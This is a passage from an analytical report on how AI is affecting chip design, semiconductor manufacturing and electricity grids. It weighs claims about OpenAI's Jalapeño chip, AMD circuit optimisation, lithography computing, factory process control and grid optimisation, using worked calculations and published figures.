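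Other accounts time the development differently. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Another account starts the nine months at the first logic code, and a third gives under 20 months from concept to the first physical chips.

These figures mostly fit together. Shan and colleagues date the start of the work to the middle of 2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, which gives the 16 months. Nine months before the tape-out was February 2025, by which time the team could well have settled the main plan and started on the code, so OpenAI's "initial design" probably means the start of detailed design. By late August 2026 the team had spent about three months testing real chips, so the first ones must have arrived around May. Twenty months before that was September 2024, shortly after hiring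 began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design work begin |
| About February 2025 | Detailed design begins (inferred) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory (inferred) |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of use in data centres |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most chips due late in the year |

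Getting from the first hire to most of the chips will have taken more than three years, and the nine months that made the news are less than a quarter of that time.

How impressive the project looks also depends on the starting point. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months, including architecture, as typical for an advanced chip. Nine months would be half that or less, and Roach (2026), in the Tom's Hardware article *‘This is how AI should be used’*, credits OpenAI with halving the usual time. But the 16-month figure, which also includes architecture, is only 11 to 33 per cent shorter than the norm. That figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, since an established chip company would not have had to hire a team first, so a fair comparison would use a figure between nine and 16 months.

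### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI has described AI's role in general terms. According to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped engineers explore different versions of the circuits, shortened the loops of design, measurement and verification, and made the arithmetic circuits smaller, so that the team could fit more computing power on the chip without missing its deadline. In June, Tom's Hardware considered it unclear whether the two companies had used AI extensively.

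Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a physical layout and supplied the networking technology. It had already made custom AI chips for other customers for years. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* attributes the schedule to a decade of Broadcom's work on packaging, the technology that joins processor and memory chips in one unit. A company without such a partner would have had to develop this expertise itself or buy it elsewhere.

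OpenAI's small team also made choices that saved time. It designed the chip from scratch, so the chip did not have to run old software. It designed the chip only for inference and put the computing circuits on a single large piece of silicon. Shan and colleagues are enthusiastic about the chip and think AI sped up its design, but they give much of the credit to a strong team, sensible decisions and a lot of money. They note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own chips for much longer with less success. Both companies have plenty of money and AI tools, which suggests that OpenAI's team and its decisions mattered a lot.

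Engineers could also design chips quickly before language models existed. Wang cites a project that completed eleven tape-outs in five years using generators, which are programs that produce many versions of a circuit from a few settings. The chips were research processors, far simpler than Jalapeño.

The timing is another reason to doubt that AI halved the length of the project. OpenAI began using its models on the chip in early 2025. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, names the model as GPT-4o, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini. Both were far weaker than the models of late 2026, and neither could have run a large part of a chip project on its own. AI probably saved some weeks or a few months, but this is only an estimate because nobody built the same chip without AI.

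The same dates also mean that AI may now be able to do more than Jalapeño shows. OpenAI has a second generation "deep in development", and its engineers can use much better models on it. If that chip takes about as long as the first, even with a team already in place, the case for AI as the main cause will look weak. Even if it takes much less time, part of the gain will come from experience and from reusing the first design.

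AI has clearer effects after the chips arrive. Each new AI model needs kernels, short programs that carry out particular calculations efficiently on the chip. OpenAI's engineers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to get three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. All three were open-weight models, which anyone can download. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Good software for a new chip often takes a long time to arrive, so using AI to write kernels could make new chips useful sooner.

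On three publicly available models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 and answered requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI supplied these numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and were already reaching customers. Jalapeño also beat the best public Rubin results per megawatt, but only roughly matched them per dollar. The tests used single requests rather than the long exchanges typical of AI agents, which put more strain on the rest of the system.

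OpenAI did not design its Jalapeño chip for training new models, so it still relies heavily on Nvidia for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

### Smaller circuits at OpenAI and AMD

In November 2026 OpenAI published more detail about the circuits its models had redesigned in Jalapeño. A multiplier took up about 15 per cent less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two, and an adder was about 15 per cent smaller but just as fast. OpenAI estimates that the AI changes together cut the standard-cell area of the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, by about 13 per cent, and that of the matrix unit, which does most of the heavy multiplication, by about 10 per cent. In August it had given Shan and colleagues a lower figure for the vector unit, 8 per cent.

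Each saving is measured against the team's own earlier version of the same block. A first version can usually be improved, and a good engineer might have found part of the saving given a few more weeks. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the changes on real chips, which is better evidence than a simulation. The changes apply only to parts of the chip, though. If the two units held 30 per cent of a chip's cells, shrinking them by 12 per cent would free less than 4 per cent of the total.

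Engineers had used AI for this kind of work before. *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Roy, Raiman and Godil of Nvidia, describes a system that designed an adder 25 per cent smaller than the one from a leading commercial tool and just as fast. Nvidia's Hopper chip contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Nvidia built its system for one family of circuits, whereas OpenAI's general models can also rewrite the logic that controls a block and moves data through it.

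The work with the chipmaker AMD is more impressive because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving the blocks of its flagship graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most widely used for AI. According to 雷峰网, even a gain of 1 or 2 per cent can take a great deal of effort at this stage. OpenAI's models rewrote the logic code of important blocks, and Synopsys tools checked that each new version behaved like the old one and measured its power, performance and area. The best result improved these measures by 14 per cent. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture, and others into the design files for later products. It also confirmed gains of less than 10 per cent in important blocks of its next flagship central processor.

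A 14 per cent gain in one block does not make a GPU 14 per cent faster. OpenAI has not said how much of the gain came from power, speed and area, or what the average gain was across blocks. AMD has not published measurements from finished chips.

OpenAI says that progress that would normally take about a year took less than five months. That is a speed-up of at least 2.4 times, the most relevant figure so far for the claim that AI shortens chip development. The year is an estimate of AMD's usual pace, since no second team did the same work without AI. The speed-up also covers only the improvement of existing blocks. If that work takes 6 months of a 24-month project, and no other work can proceed in the meantime, doing it 2.4 times faster saves three and a half months and makes the whole project 1.17 times faster.

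AMD might reasonably use the time AI saves to improve its chips rather than release them sooner. Chip companies often plan their releases years ahead, so a team that reaches its target early may keep improving the design until the deadline. AI would then give the country better chips on the same dates. A rival would still fall further behind, but measuring project lengths would not reveal the effect.

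### Experiments on small processors

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small processors whose designs are public. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In one task, the models had to make an existing design faster. In the other, they had to design the processor from scratch, given a written specification and an outline of the connections.

The score combined the number of instructions the processor completed per clock tick, on programs the model had not seen, with an estimate of the processor's maximum clock speed. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Across 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average on both processors in the first task when each run could use about 112,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. On PicoRV32, it scored about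 twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series.

All five models did better when they started from scratch. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a scale that OpenAI adjusted to make results comparable. The models had more freedom because a new design does not have to preserve someone else's choices about where to store data. The task was also easier in some ways, because they could omit features of the originals, such as performance counters.

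These experiments compare AI models with one another and do not measure how much engineering time the models save. The area limit is very loose, since no company would accept a processor 16 times larger for a modest gain in speed. OpenAI also did not test the timing after layout, and it acknowledges that future tests need stricter limits. The processors are tiny by commercial standards. Still, the results show that models can now redesign a whole small processor, whereas two years earlier researchers mostly tested them on short pieces of code.

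### The design-software companies and late projects

Most chip companies will get AI through their design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). The main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all now sell AI agents. Cadence's ChipStack works on early tasks such as writing code and tests. Siemens has added agents to its verification software, Questa One, to plan checks, run them and investigate failures. Synopsys reports a speedup of up to 50 times on one selected task, getting to validated logic code.

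TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has worked on AI tools with Synopsys and Cadence. Reuters reported in September 2025 that, for some design problems, the tools had found better solutions than TSMC's engineers had. A TSMC manager said the software took five minutes to do a job that took a designer two days.

These claims may all be true, but they cover only selected tasks. "Up to" describes the best case, and the companies choose which cases to publish. Wang warns against multiplying or comparing the figures, because the suppliers start and stop timing at different points and have different standards for a finished result.

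OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate design software as an engineer would. It is meant to read reports of timing errors and failed checks and propose a better circuit. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it can abandon bad designs early, since each full check of a large block uses expensive computing time and software licences.

Industry surveys show that chip design has much room for improvement. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey, 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded on the first attempt, down from 24 per cent in 2022, and 75 per cent finished late. The companies reported their own results. Siemens, which sponsored the survey, sells verification tools and benefits if customers worry about faults, though that alone does not make the figures wrong.

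The survey shows that a decade of better software, including several years of AI layout tools, did not make projects reliable. Chips became more complicated over the same period, and companies may have used their better tools to attempt harder designs. The survey predates most of today's agents, so it cannot show that they fail, but the same could happen with them. A company that can verify twice as much logic in a year may well build a chip with twice as much and finish just as late.

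If agents do shorten whole projects, later surveys should show fewer late projects and more chips that work the first time, at least among designs of similar difficulty. Those results would be better evidence than any supplier's figure for a single task.

### Chinese design software

Chinese companies are building similar tools. In September 2026 Empyrean Technology, a leading Chinese supplier of design software, claimed that AI agents had cut one design task from four weeks to one. PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026), a report from a Polish technology site, notes that the company's figure applies to a single task, not the development of a whole chip. If the task comes up once in an 18-month project, the saving is three weeks out of 78, or about 4 per cent. It would be larger if engineers had to repeat the task.

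The fourfold speed-up and Synopsys's 50-fold figure are almost no evidence of which country has the better agents, because the companies measured different tasks from different starting points. A large speed-up is easier to achieve when the original process is slow.

Empyrean's more basic problem is that its software does not yet cover the whole design process well. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) describes how the company has been buying and investing in other firms to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation. An AI agent needs these tools to find out whether its changes work. OpenAI's models could improve AMD's circuits partly because Synopsys software could check every attempt. A Chinese agent that proposed equally good changes but had weaker checking tools would have to leave more of the checking to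 engineers.

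## Chip manufacturing

A better chip design is worth little until a factory can make it. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and depend mainly on TSMC, so a country could have the world's best designers and still need a foreign company to make its chips. The factory also limits how good a chip can be. OpenAI's models shrank some circuits on the Jalapeño chip by 10 to 15 per cent. TSMC says its 2-nanometre manufacturing process uses 25 to 30 per cent less power than its 3-nanometre one at the same speed, and that gain applies to nearly all the logic on a chip.

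Manufacturing is also the slower half of the loop between AI and chips.

### How long manufacturing takes

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds dozens or hundreds of chips. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material and cover it with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto the photoresist, and another machine etches that pattern into the film. An advanced chip needs many layers and hundreds of steps.

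The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the factory, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks. The longest total, 26 weeks, is close to the time between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first chips, which was about six months.

Wafers spend much of this time waiting for machines. A wafer's average time in a factory equals the number of wafers in progress divided by the number finished each day, so a factory with 120,000 wafers in progress that finishes 1,200 a day takes an average of 100 days to finish each one. Better scheduling can shorten the queues. TSMC now calculates its schedules on GPUs, and Nvidia (2026) reports that this has led to "notable improvements in fab productivity" but gives no figure.

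A new manufacturing process takes years to develop. TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 and of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and it had started work on each long before. Development is slow partly because engineers learn from finished wafers. If a wafer takes four months to make, they can complete only three full rounds of trial and correction in a year. They partly get around this by running many experiments at once and by sending some wafers through only a few steps. Even experienced, well-funded companies can fall years behind schedule. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but did not ship chips made with it in volume until 2019.

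John VerWey of Georgetown University found in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Customers typically wait 12 to 18 months for one. The newest type arrives in about 250 crates and takes 250 engineers around six months to install. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019.

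### Computing the masks

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly

R = kλ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on everything else, including the mask. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, give a resolution of 38 nanometres for machines with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which makes k about 0.27.

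At such sizes, light blurs the pattern. Corners come out round and lines come out too short, so engineers distort the mask in the opposite direction. They calculate the distortion from the pattern they want and a model of the optics and photoresist. Early software looked up each correction in a table, while later software repeatedly simulated the print and moved the mask's edges. The most thorough method, inverse lithography, treats the mask as a grid of pixels and searches for the grid whose simulated print comes closest to the target. It gives better prints but needs so much computing that chipmakers have mostly kept it for small trouble spots, according to Yang and colleagues.

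A neural network can help by producing a nearly correct mask, which conventional physical methods then finish. Nvidia had already moved the calculation to GPUs, which made it 45 to nearly 60 times faster in tests with TSMC, according to Design And Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production*. Nvidia reported in 2024 that adding the neural network made the GPU version twice as fast.

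The gain in actual use is much smaller than in the tests. In June 2026 Nvidia put the improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time at 20 to 50 per cent over ordinary processors with the same cost of ownership. The price of GPUs probably explains much of the difference, since the tests measured only speed. Most of the improvement comes from running known physics on faster hardware, which is not really AI.

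Computing one chip's masks can take 30 million hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC, Synopsys using Nvidia's AI capable cuLitho for production*. That is about a month on 40,000 processors, so cutting the time by 20 to 50 per cent would save 6 to 16 days. The saving is smaller in practice because the factory can often start on the first layers before the later masks are ready. Quality may improve more than speed if cheaper computing lets chipmakers use inverse lithography on whole chips.

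Better masks cannot improve resolution as much as a better lithography machine can. For a dense pattern printed in one exposure, the process factor k cannot fall below 0.25. At that limit, the smallest features printed by a machine using 193-nanometre light would shrink from 38 nanometres to about 36, while an EUV machine can print features of 13 nanometres.

### Predicting measurements and adjusting machines

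Factories measure only a sample of their wafers, because measuring takes time and some methods destroy the wafer. In virtual metrology, a model instead uses readings from sensors in the machine, such as temperature and gas pressure, to predict a property of the finished layer, such as film thickness.

The South Korean memory maker SK hynix has used virtual metrology in mass production since December 2022, with software from Gauss Labs, a start-up it has invested in. By February 2024 the software had covered more than 50 million wafers, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*.

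The predictions are most useful when they feed a controller that adjusts the machine between wafers. Suppose a film should be 50 nanometres thick and grows by half a nanometre a second. If the model predicts that the last wafer's film is 51 nanometres thick, the controller could shorten the next deposition by two seconds. In practice it might shorten it by only one second, correcting half the error, in case the prediction is wrong. A factory that instead measured one wafer in 25 would notice the drift much later.

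SK hynix initially reported that Gauss Labs' Panoptes VM software cut variability in its film deposition by an average of 21.5 per cent. After an upgrade, the reduction was about 29 per cent. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* adds that yield, the share of chips that work, also rose, though it gives no figure. These are some of the best production figures available for AI in chip factories, but they come from the software's user and seller, and neither describes a comparison group.

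A 29 per cent cut in the standard deviation of film thickness can reduce failures by much more than 29 per cent. If the tolerance is 2 nanometres either way, cutting the standard deviation from 1 nanometre to 0.71 lowers the share of films that fail from about 4.6 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if few chips were failing because of film thickness, the factory's total output will barely change.

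TSMC's version uses hundreds of thousands of process parameters across thousands of steps. Nvidia says it brought a "significant reduction in process variation" but again gives no number.

### Finding the causes of defects

Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A large AI chip might cover 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of the chips are free of defects. Halving the number of defects raises this to 67 per cent, so the same wafers give almost half as many good chips again. Halving it a second time adds only another 22 per cent. Chipmakers can also sell some faulty chips with the damaged parts switched off, which makes the real gains smaller.

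AI helps engineers find defects and trace their causes. Vision models sort the defects in microscope images of a wafer by type, and TSMC uses such models to find flaws a few nanometres across. Other software compares the histories of good and bad wafers to work out which machine or setting caused the problem. SK hynix (2026) uses predicted measurements to spot machines that should behave identically but don't, which was difficult when it had measurements for only a few wafers. Since 2025 it has also used a program that estimates how much each sensor reading contributes to a predicted misalignment between layers, so engineers know where to look first.

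Neither company has said how much sooner its engineers now find a fault, or how much sooner a new process reaches a good yield. The second figure would matter more for a national lead. After finding a cause, engineers may still have to change a part or a chemical and wait for new wafers to confirm the repair.

### The Lam Research experiment

Each step in the factory has a recipe, the list of settings for the machine. Engineers usually develop recipes by trial and error, and staff at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, tested whether algorithms could do it more cheaply. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, a game in which players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by choosing 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. A simulator returned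 six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, based on real costs. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target.

Three senior and three junior engineers played, all with doctorates. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Three kinds of Bayesian optimisation algorithm then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes, and beat the best engineer in only 13 of the 300. The researchers let one attempt run past the limit, and it cost $739,000.

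The algorithms did much better when they took over from the expert partway through. In an interview in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik explained that without guidance they "just got lost" in the huge space of possible recipes. The engineers struggled near the target because they usually changed one or two settings at a time but had to satisfy all six measurements at once. The algorithms could change all the settings together. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover. It was higher if the handover came earlier, when the algorithms still had too little guidance, or later, after further expert trials had stopped helping.

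Halving the cost is a good result, but it was shown for only one process step, in a simulator, with one expert's data. The researchers found the best moment for the handover by testing five options 100 times each, which a real laboratory cannot afford. The expert had also narrowed the range of settings, which raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold. The cheaper method may not be faster, because the engineers tested about four recipes in each batch, whereas the algorithms tested one at a time.

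*Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) reports that a real recipe takes half a day to test, while a simulated one takes eight minutes. Examining a deep hole with an electron microscope can take another 12 to 120 hours.

### Recipe search since 2023

The algorithms in Lam's game had no prior information about plasmas or silicon. Language models are trained on textbooks, so they might take over some of the expert's early work. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated machine that deposits films one atomic layer at a time. The models had to find the shortest doses of two gases that would still give full growth. They reported success in all but one of 200 runs, often after fewer than 20 trials. But they judged their own success, and their answers varied widely from run to run. When runs on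 a slow process started from very short doses, GPT-5 stopped on average at 86 per cent of full growth. The task also had only two settings, compared with 11 in Lam's game.

A harder task is improving the recipes that tell software how to correct masks. These recipes can run to tens of thousands of lines because engineers keep adding rules for awkward patterns. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits a recipe, runs a commercial lithography simulator and records what it learned before trying again. After ten trials on each layout, the agent had cut the average worst printing error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one type of layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. Bayesian optimisation barely reduced the error on either, because it could only tune settings chosen in advance, while the agent could write new rules. The layouts came from an academic version of a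 45-nanometre process, a generation that reached the market in 2007, and nobody printed the results on a wafer.

Agents have also begun to run real machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent wrote recipes from a laboratory's calibration records, and a deposition machine carried them out on four samples. The work exposed 16 ways the connection between agent and machine could fail.

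Lam Research (2026) still plans to spend over $3 billion on laboratories in five years, to raise its capacity for experiments, already above a million a year, by more than half. It probably would not make this investment if it expected AI to replace most physical experiments soon. It says it has sped up process development by up to 2.5 times in recent work with customers, and it credits its network of laboratories, not AI.

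### What AI cannot easily supply

Chip factories rely heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use but have never fully written down. An engineer may know that a certain chamber misbehaves for a day after cleaning without knowing why. Intel built new factories as exact copies of old ones, down to details such as pipe lengths, because it could not be sure which details mattered. TSMC trained American recruits in Taiwan and flew Taiwanese technicians to Arizona. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) count this hard-to-copy expertise and plants that cost tens of billions of dollars among the barriers that protect the leading chipmakers.

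Some of the knowledge is written down, but companies guard it as closely as their chip designs, so public language models have seen little of it. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) reports that, as a result, models propose steps that a factory's machines cannot carry out, or settings outside the range its engineers have approved. It recommends checking each proposal against the factory's rules, which works only for a company that already has good rules. Leading companies also have more data, so a factory that processes millions of wafers can train a better model of its own machines than a newcomer can.

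Materials and equipment are harder still to replace with software. A few Japanese companies supply most advanced photoresists. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (2026) explains that a photoresist's chemistry and a factory's settings limit each other. Switching to a new photoresist may therefore mean redeveloping the steps around it.

### Could AI help a latecomer catch up?

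There is a reasonable case that AI could help a latecomer catch up in chip manufacturing. In Lam's game, junior engineers spent twice as much as senior ones, so a tool that gave juniors better guidance would help most where senior engineers are scarce. AI can also turn scattered records into usable lessons. When Li and colleagues stopped their agent from revising its notes, its final error on the first type of layer rose from 5.4 to 8.1 nanometres, though its error on the second type hardly changed. The agent ran on a small open-weight Chinese model. A latecomer also has the advantage of knowing the target is possible.

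Most of the team is at ShanghaiTech University, so their work shows that Chinese researchers can build such tools, but not that a Chinese factory has used one to reach a good yield sooner. An agent also needs records or experiments to learn from. The laboratory records in the mirror experiment were incomplete and partly out of date, even though the laboratory had made them for its own use. A latecomer will have no records for a process it has never run. It can run experiments instead, but these take wafers, machines and time.

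China's largest gains so far have come from experienced engineers and persistent effort. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, in 2017. By 2023 SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei phones without EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China. Instead, it printed the finest layers in several exposures, as TSMC had done years earlier. This technique adds steps, cost and chances for defects. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

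## Electricity grids

AI chips are useful only where there is enough electricity to run them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much electricity at its peak as 65 households. Factories, railways and homes also need electricity, so a country that can expand its power supply quickly benefits even if it never trains a leading model.

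Grid engineers do a lot of calculation, and AI can speed up much of it. But new power also needs permits, transformers and construction crews, which account for most of the wait.

### Demand and new capacity

Data centres worldwide could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as now, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt (GW), which comes to 8.8 TWh over a full year. The 2030 total would be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, but the growth is concentrated in a few places. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030.

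Data centres matter much less to electricity demand in China than in the United States. 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from the country's energy regulator, reports total consumption of 8,944 TWh in the first ten months of 2026. Industry used 5,637 TWh of that, and internet data services used 89 TWh. The data services figure was 41 per cent higher than a year earlier and accounted for about 8 per cent of the growth in Chinese demand, but it was only 1 per cent of the total. The category may miss some data centres that companies run for themselves, but that would not explain such a large difference from the United States.

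China also builds far more generating capacity than the United States. It added 543 GW in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW that year, and developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Much of the planned capacity was still unfinished at midyear. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* lists 11.5 GW of solar farms, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants for the first six months.

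| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW |
| Capacity expected in 2026 | 86 GW (planned in February) | Over 350 GW |
| Electricity in 2026 | About 4,390 TWh generated | About 10,800 TWh used |
| New long-distance lines | 888 miles in 2024 | Four ultra-high-voltage lines in 2025 |

China's 2026 forecasts come from its power industry association, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). The American forecast was the EIA's latest when EconoTimes reported it in December 2026.

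The tenfold gap in new capacity overstates the difference in energy. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce little or nothing for much of the year. China had 4,160 GW installed at the end of October 2026, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), but its consumption up to then averaged about 1,230 GW, or 30 per cent of that. The American figures also leave out small rooftop systems and include batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. Even so, Chinese consumption should grow by more than 400 TWh in 2026, nearly as much as all the world's data centres use in a year.

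Long-distance lines are an American weakness. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), a group that campaigns for more transmission, counts 888 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, down from nearly 4,000 in 2013. pv magazine's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025) puts the need at 5,000 miles a year or more for the cheapest future grid. American utilities spend heavily on other lines, however. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) counts 8,700 to 12,500 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2023, including smaller lines, upgrades and rebuilds. According to S&P Global, China had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines by the end of 2025, and its provinces could send each other 370 GW.

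### Optimal power flow

Grid operators must decide, every few minutes, how much each power plant should produce. The calculation behind this decision is called optimal power flow. The French engineer Jacques Carpentier first set it out in 1962. In simple form, it is:

minimise Σ cᵢ(pᵢ)

subject to

generation − demand = net flow out, at every node,

|fₗ| ≤ Fₗ, on every line l,

Vmin ≤ Vₖ ≤ Vmax, at every node k.

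Here pᵢ is the output of plant i and cᵢ is its cost. Each plant has a minimum and maximum output. The flow on line l is fₗ, and the most the line can safely carry is Fₗ. Vₖ is the voltage at node k, a point where lines, plants or customers meet.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour and a plant in the city charges $60. If the line from the distant plant can carry only 70 MW, the cheapest plan takes 70 MW from the distant plant and 30 MW from the local one, for a total of $3,200 an hour. If the line could carry 80 MW, the total would fall to $2,800. The extra cost caused by a full line is called congestion cost.

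The real problem is much harder, partly because of the physics of alternating current. If we ignore losses, the power flowing along a line between nodes 1 and 2 is

f = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / x,

where θ measures the timing of the voltage wave at each end and x is the line's reactance, its resistance to changes in current. Because the equation multiplies voltages together and takes a sine, the set of workable plans has an awkward shape. A solver can settle on a plan that beats every similar plan but is not the best. Operators also can't choose the path electricity takes, since it spreads over every available route, and raising output at one plant changes the flow on lines hundreds of miles away.

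The plan must also keep working if any single line or plant fails. On a grid with 10,000 lines, that means 10,000 more cases to check. Some plants take hours to start, so operators must decide in advance which ones to switch on. With 100 plants, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

Operators therefore simplify the flow equations. A common simplification treats all voltages as equal and replaces the sine of each angle with the angle itself, which makes the equations linear and quick to solve. Engineers then check the answer against the full physics and adjust it. In 2012, Mary Cain, Richard O'Neill and Anya Castillo of the US energy regulator estimated that such approximations may waste tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide.

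### Learned shortcuts and hard limits

Surrogate models are well suited to electricity grids because operators solve nearly the same problem repeatedly. A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can use the pattern of demand to predict the best output for each power plant in milliseconds.

But the network's answer may break a limit, for instance by putting 72 MW on the 70 MW line in the example above. The error is less than 3 per cent, and the answer looks better than the correct one because the cost falls to $3,120. A line that carries too much current heats up, sags and may touch a tree. Equipment then disconnects it automatically, and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may also overload. In August 2003 several lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while carrying less than their rated limits, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.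 Voltage limits matter as much. Excessive voltage caused the blackout across Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

A warm start avoids this danger by using the network's prediction only as the starting point for a conventional solver, which then improves it step by step and enforces every limit. If the solver usually needs 40 steps and a good starting point cuts that to ten, it finishes four times faster. A bad prediction only wastes time. A network can also predict which limits will matter. Out of 10,000 lines, perhaps 20 will reach their limits, so the solver can work with those 20 and check the rest afterwards.

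Other methods repair the prediction directly. *DC3* (2021), by Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter, uses a neural network to predict some of the variables, solves the physical equations for the others so that supply and demand balance, and then adjusts the result to fit within the limits. On a test grid with 57 nodes, it was about ten times faster than a standard open-source solver, and its solutions had almost the same generation cost. Versions without the repair steps broke some of the limits. Large grids have thousands of nodes, and their operators already use much better solvers than the one in this test.

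Learned models can be used more freely in grid planning than in a control room because small violations matter less. A planning engineer may only want to know which of 1,000 possible lines deserve a closer look.

### Running the existing grid

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in electricity grids. Operators keep spare plants running in case demand is higher or the wind weaker than forecast, so more accurate forecasts let them run fewer. In 2019 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that predicting the output of 700 MW of wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20 per cent. They measured that gain against a low baseline, making no delivery commitments in advance, and the wind farms produced no more electricity than before.

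China has similar systems. Alibaba reported in 2024 that its weather model, Baguan, had helped the grid in Shandong province forecast demand with about 98 per cent accuracy when temperatures fell sharply. Ordinary forecasts are often about that accurate on calm days, so the figure is hard to judge without the old method's accuracy on the same days. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, which run nearly all of China's grid, have also built their own large models, called Guangming and 大瓦特 ("big watt") respectively. Their uses include inspecting lines from drone photographs and helping staff deal with faults. This saves labour and probably prevents some failures, but it is hard to express either effect in gigawatts.

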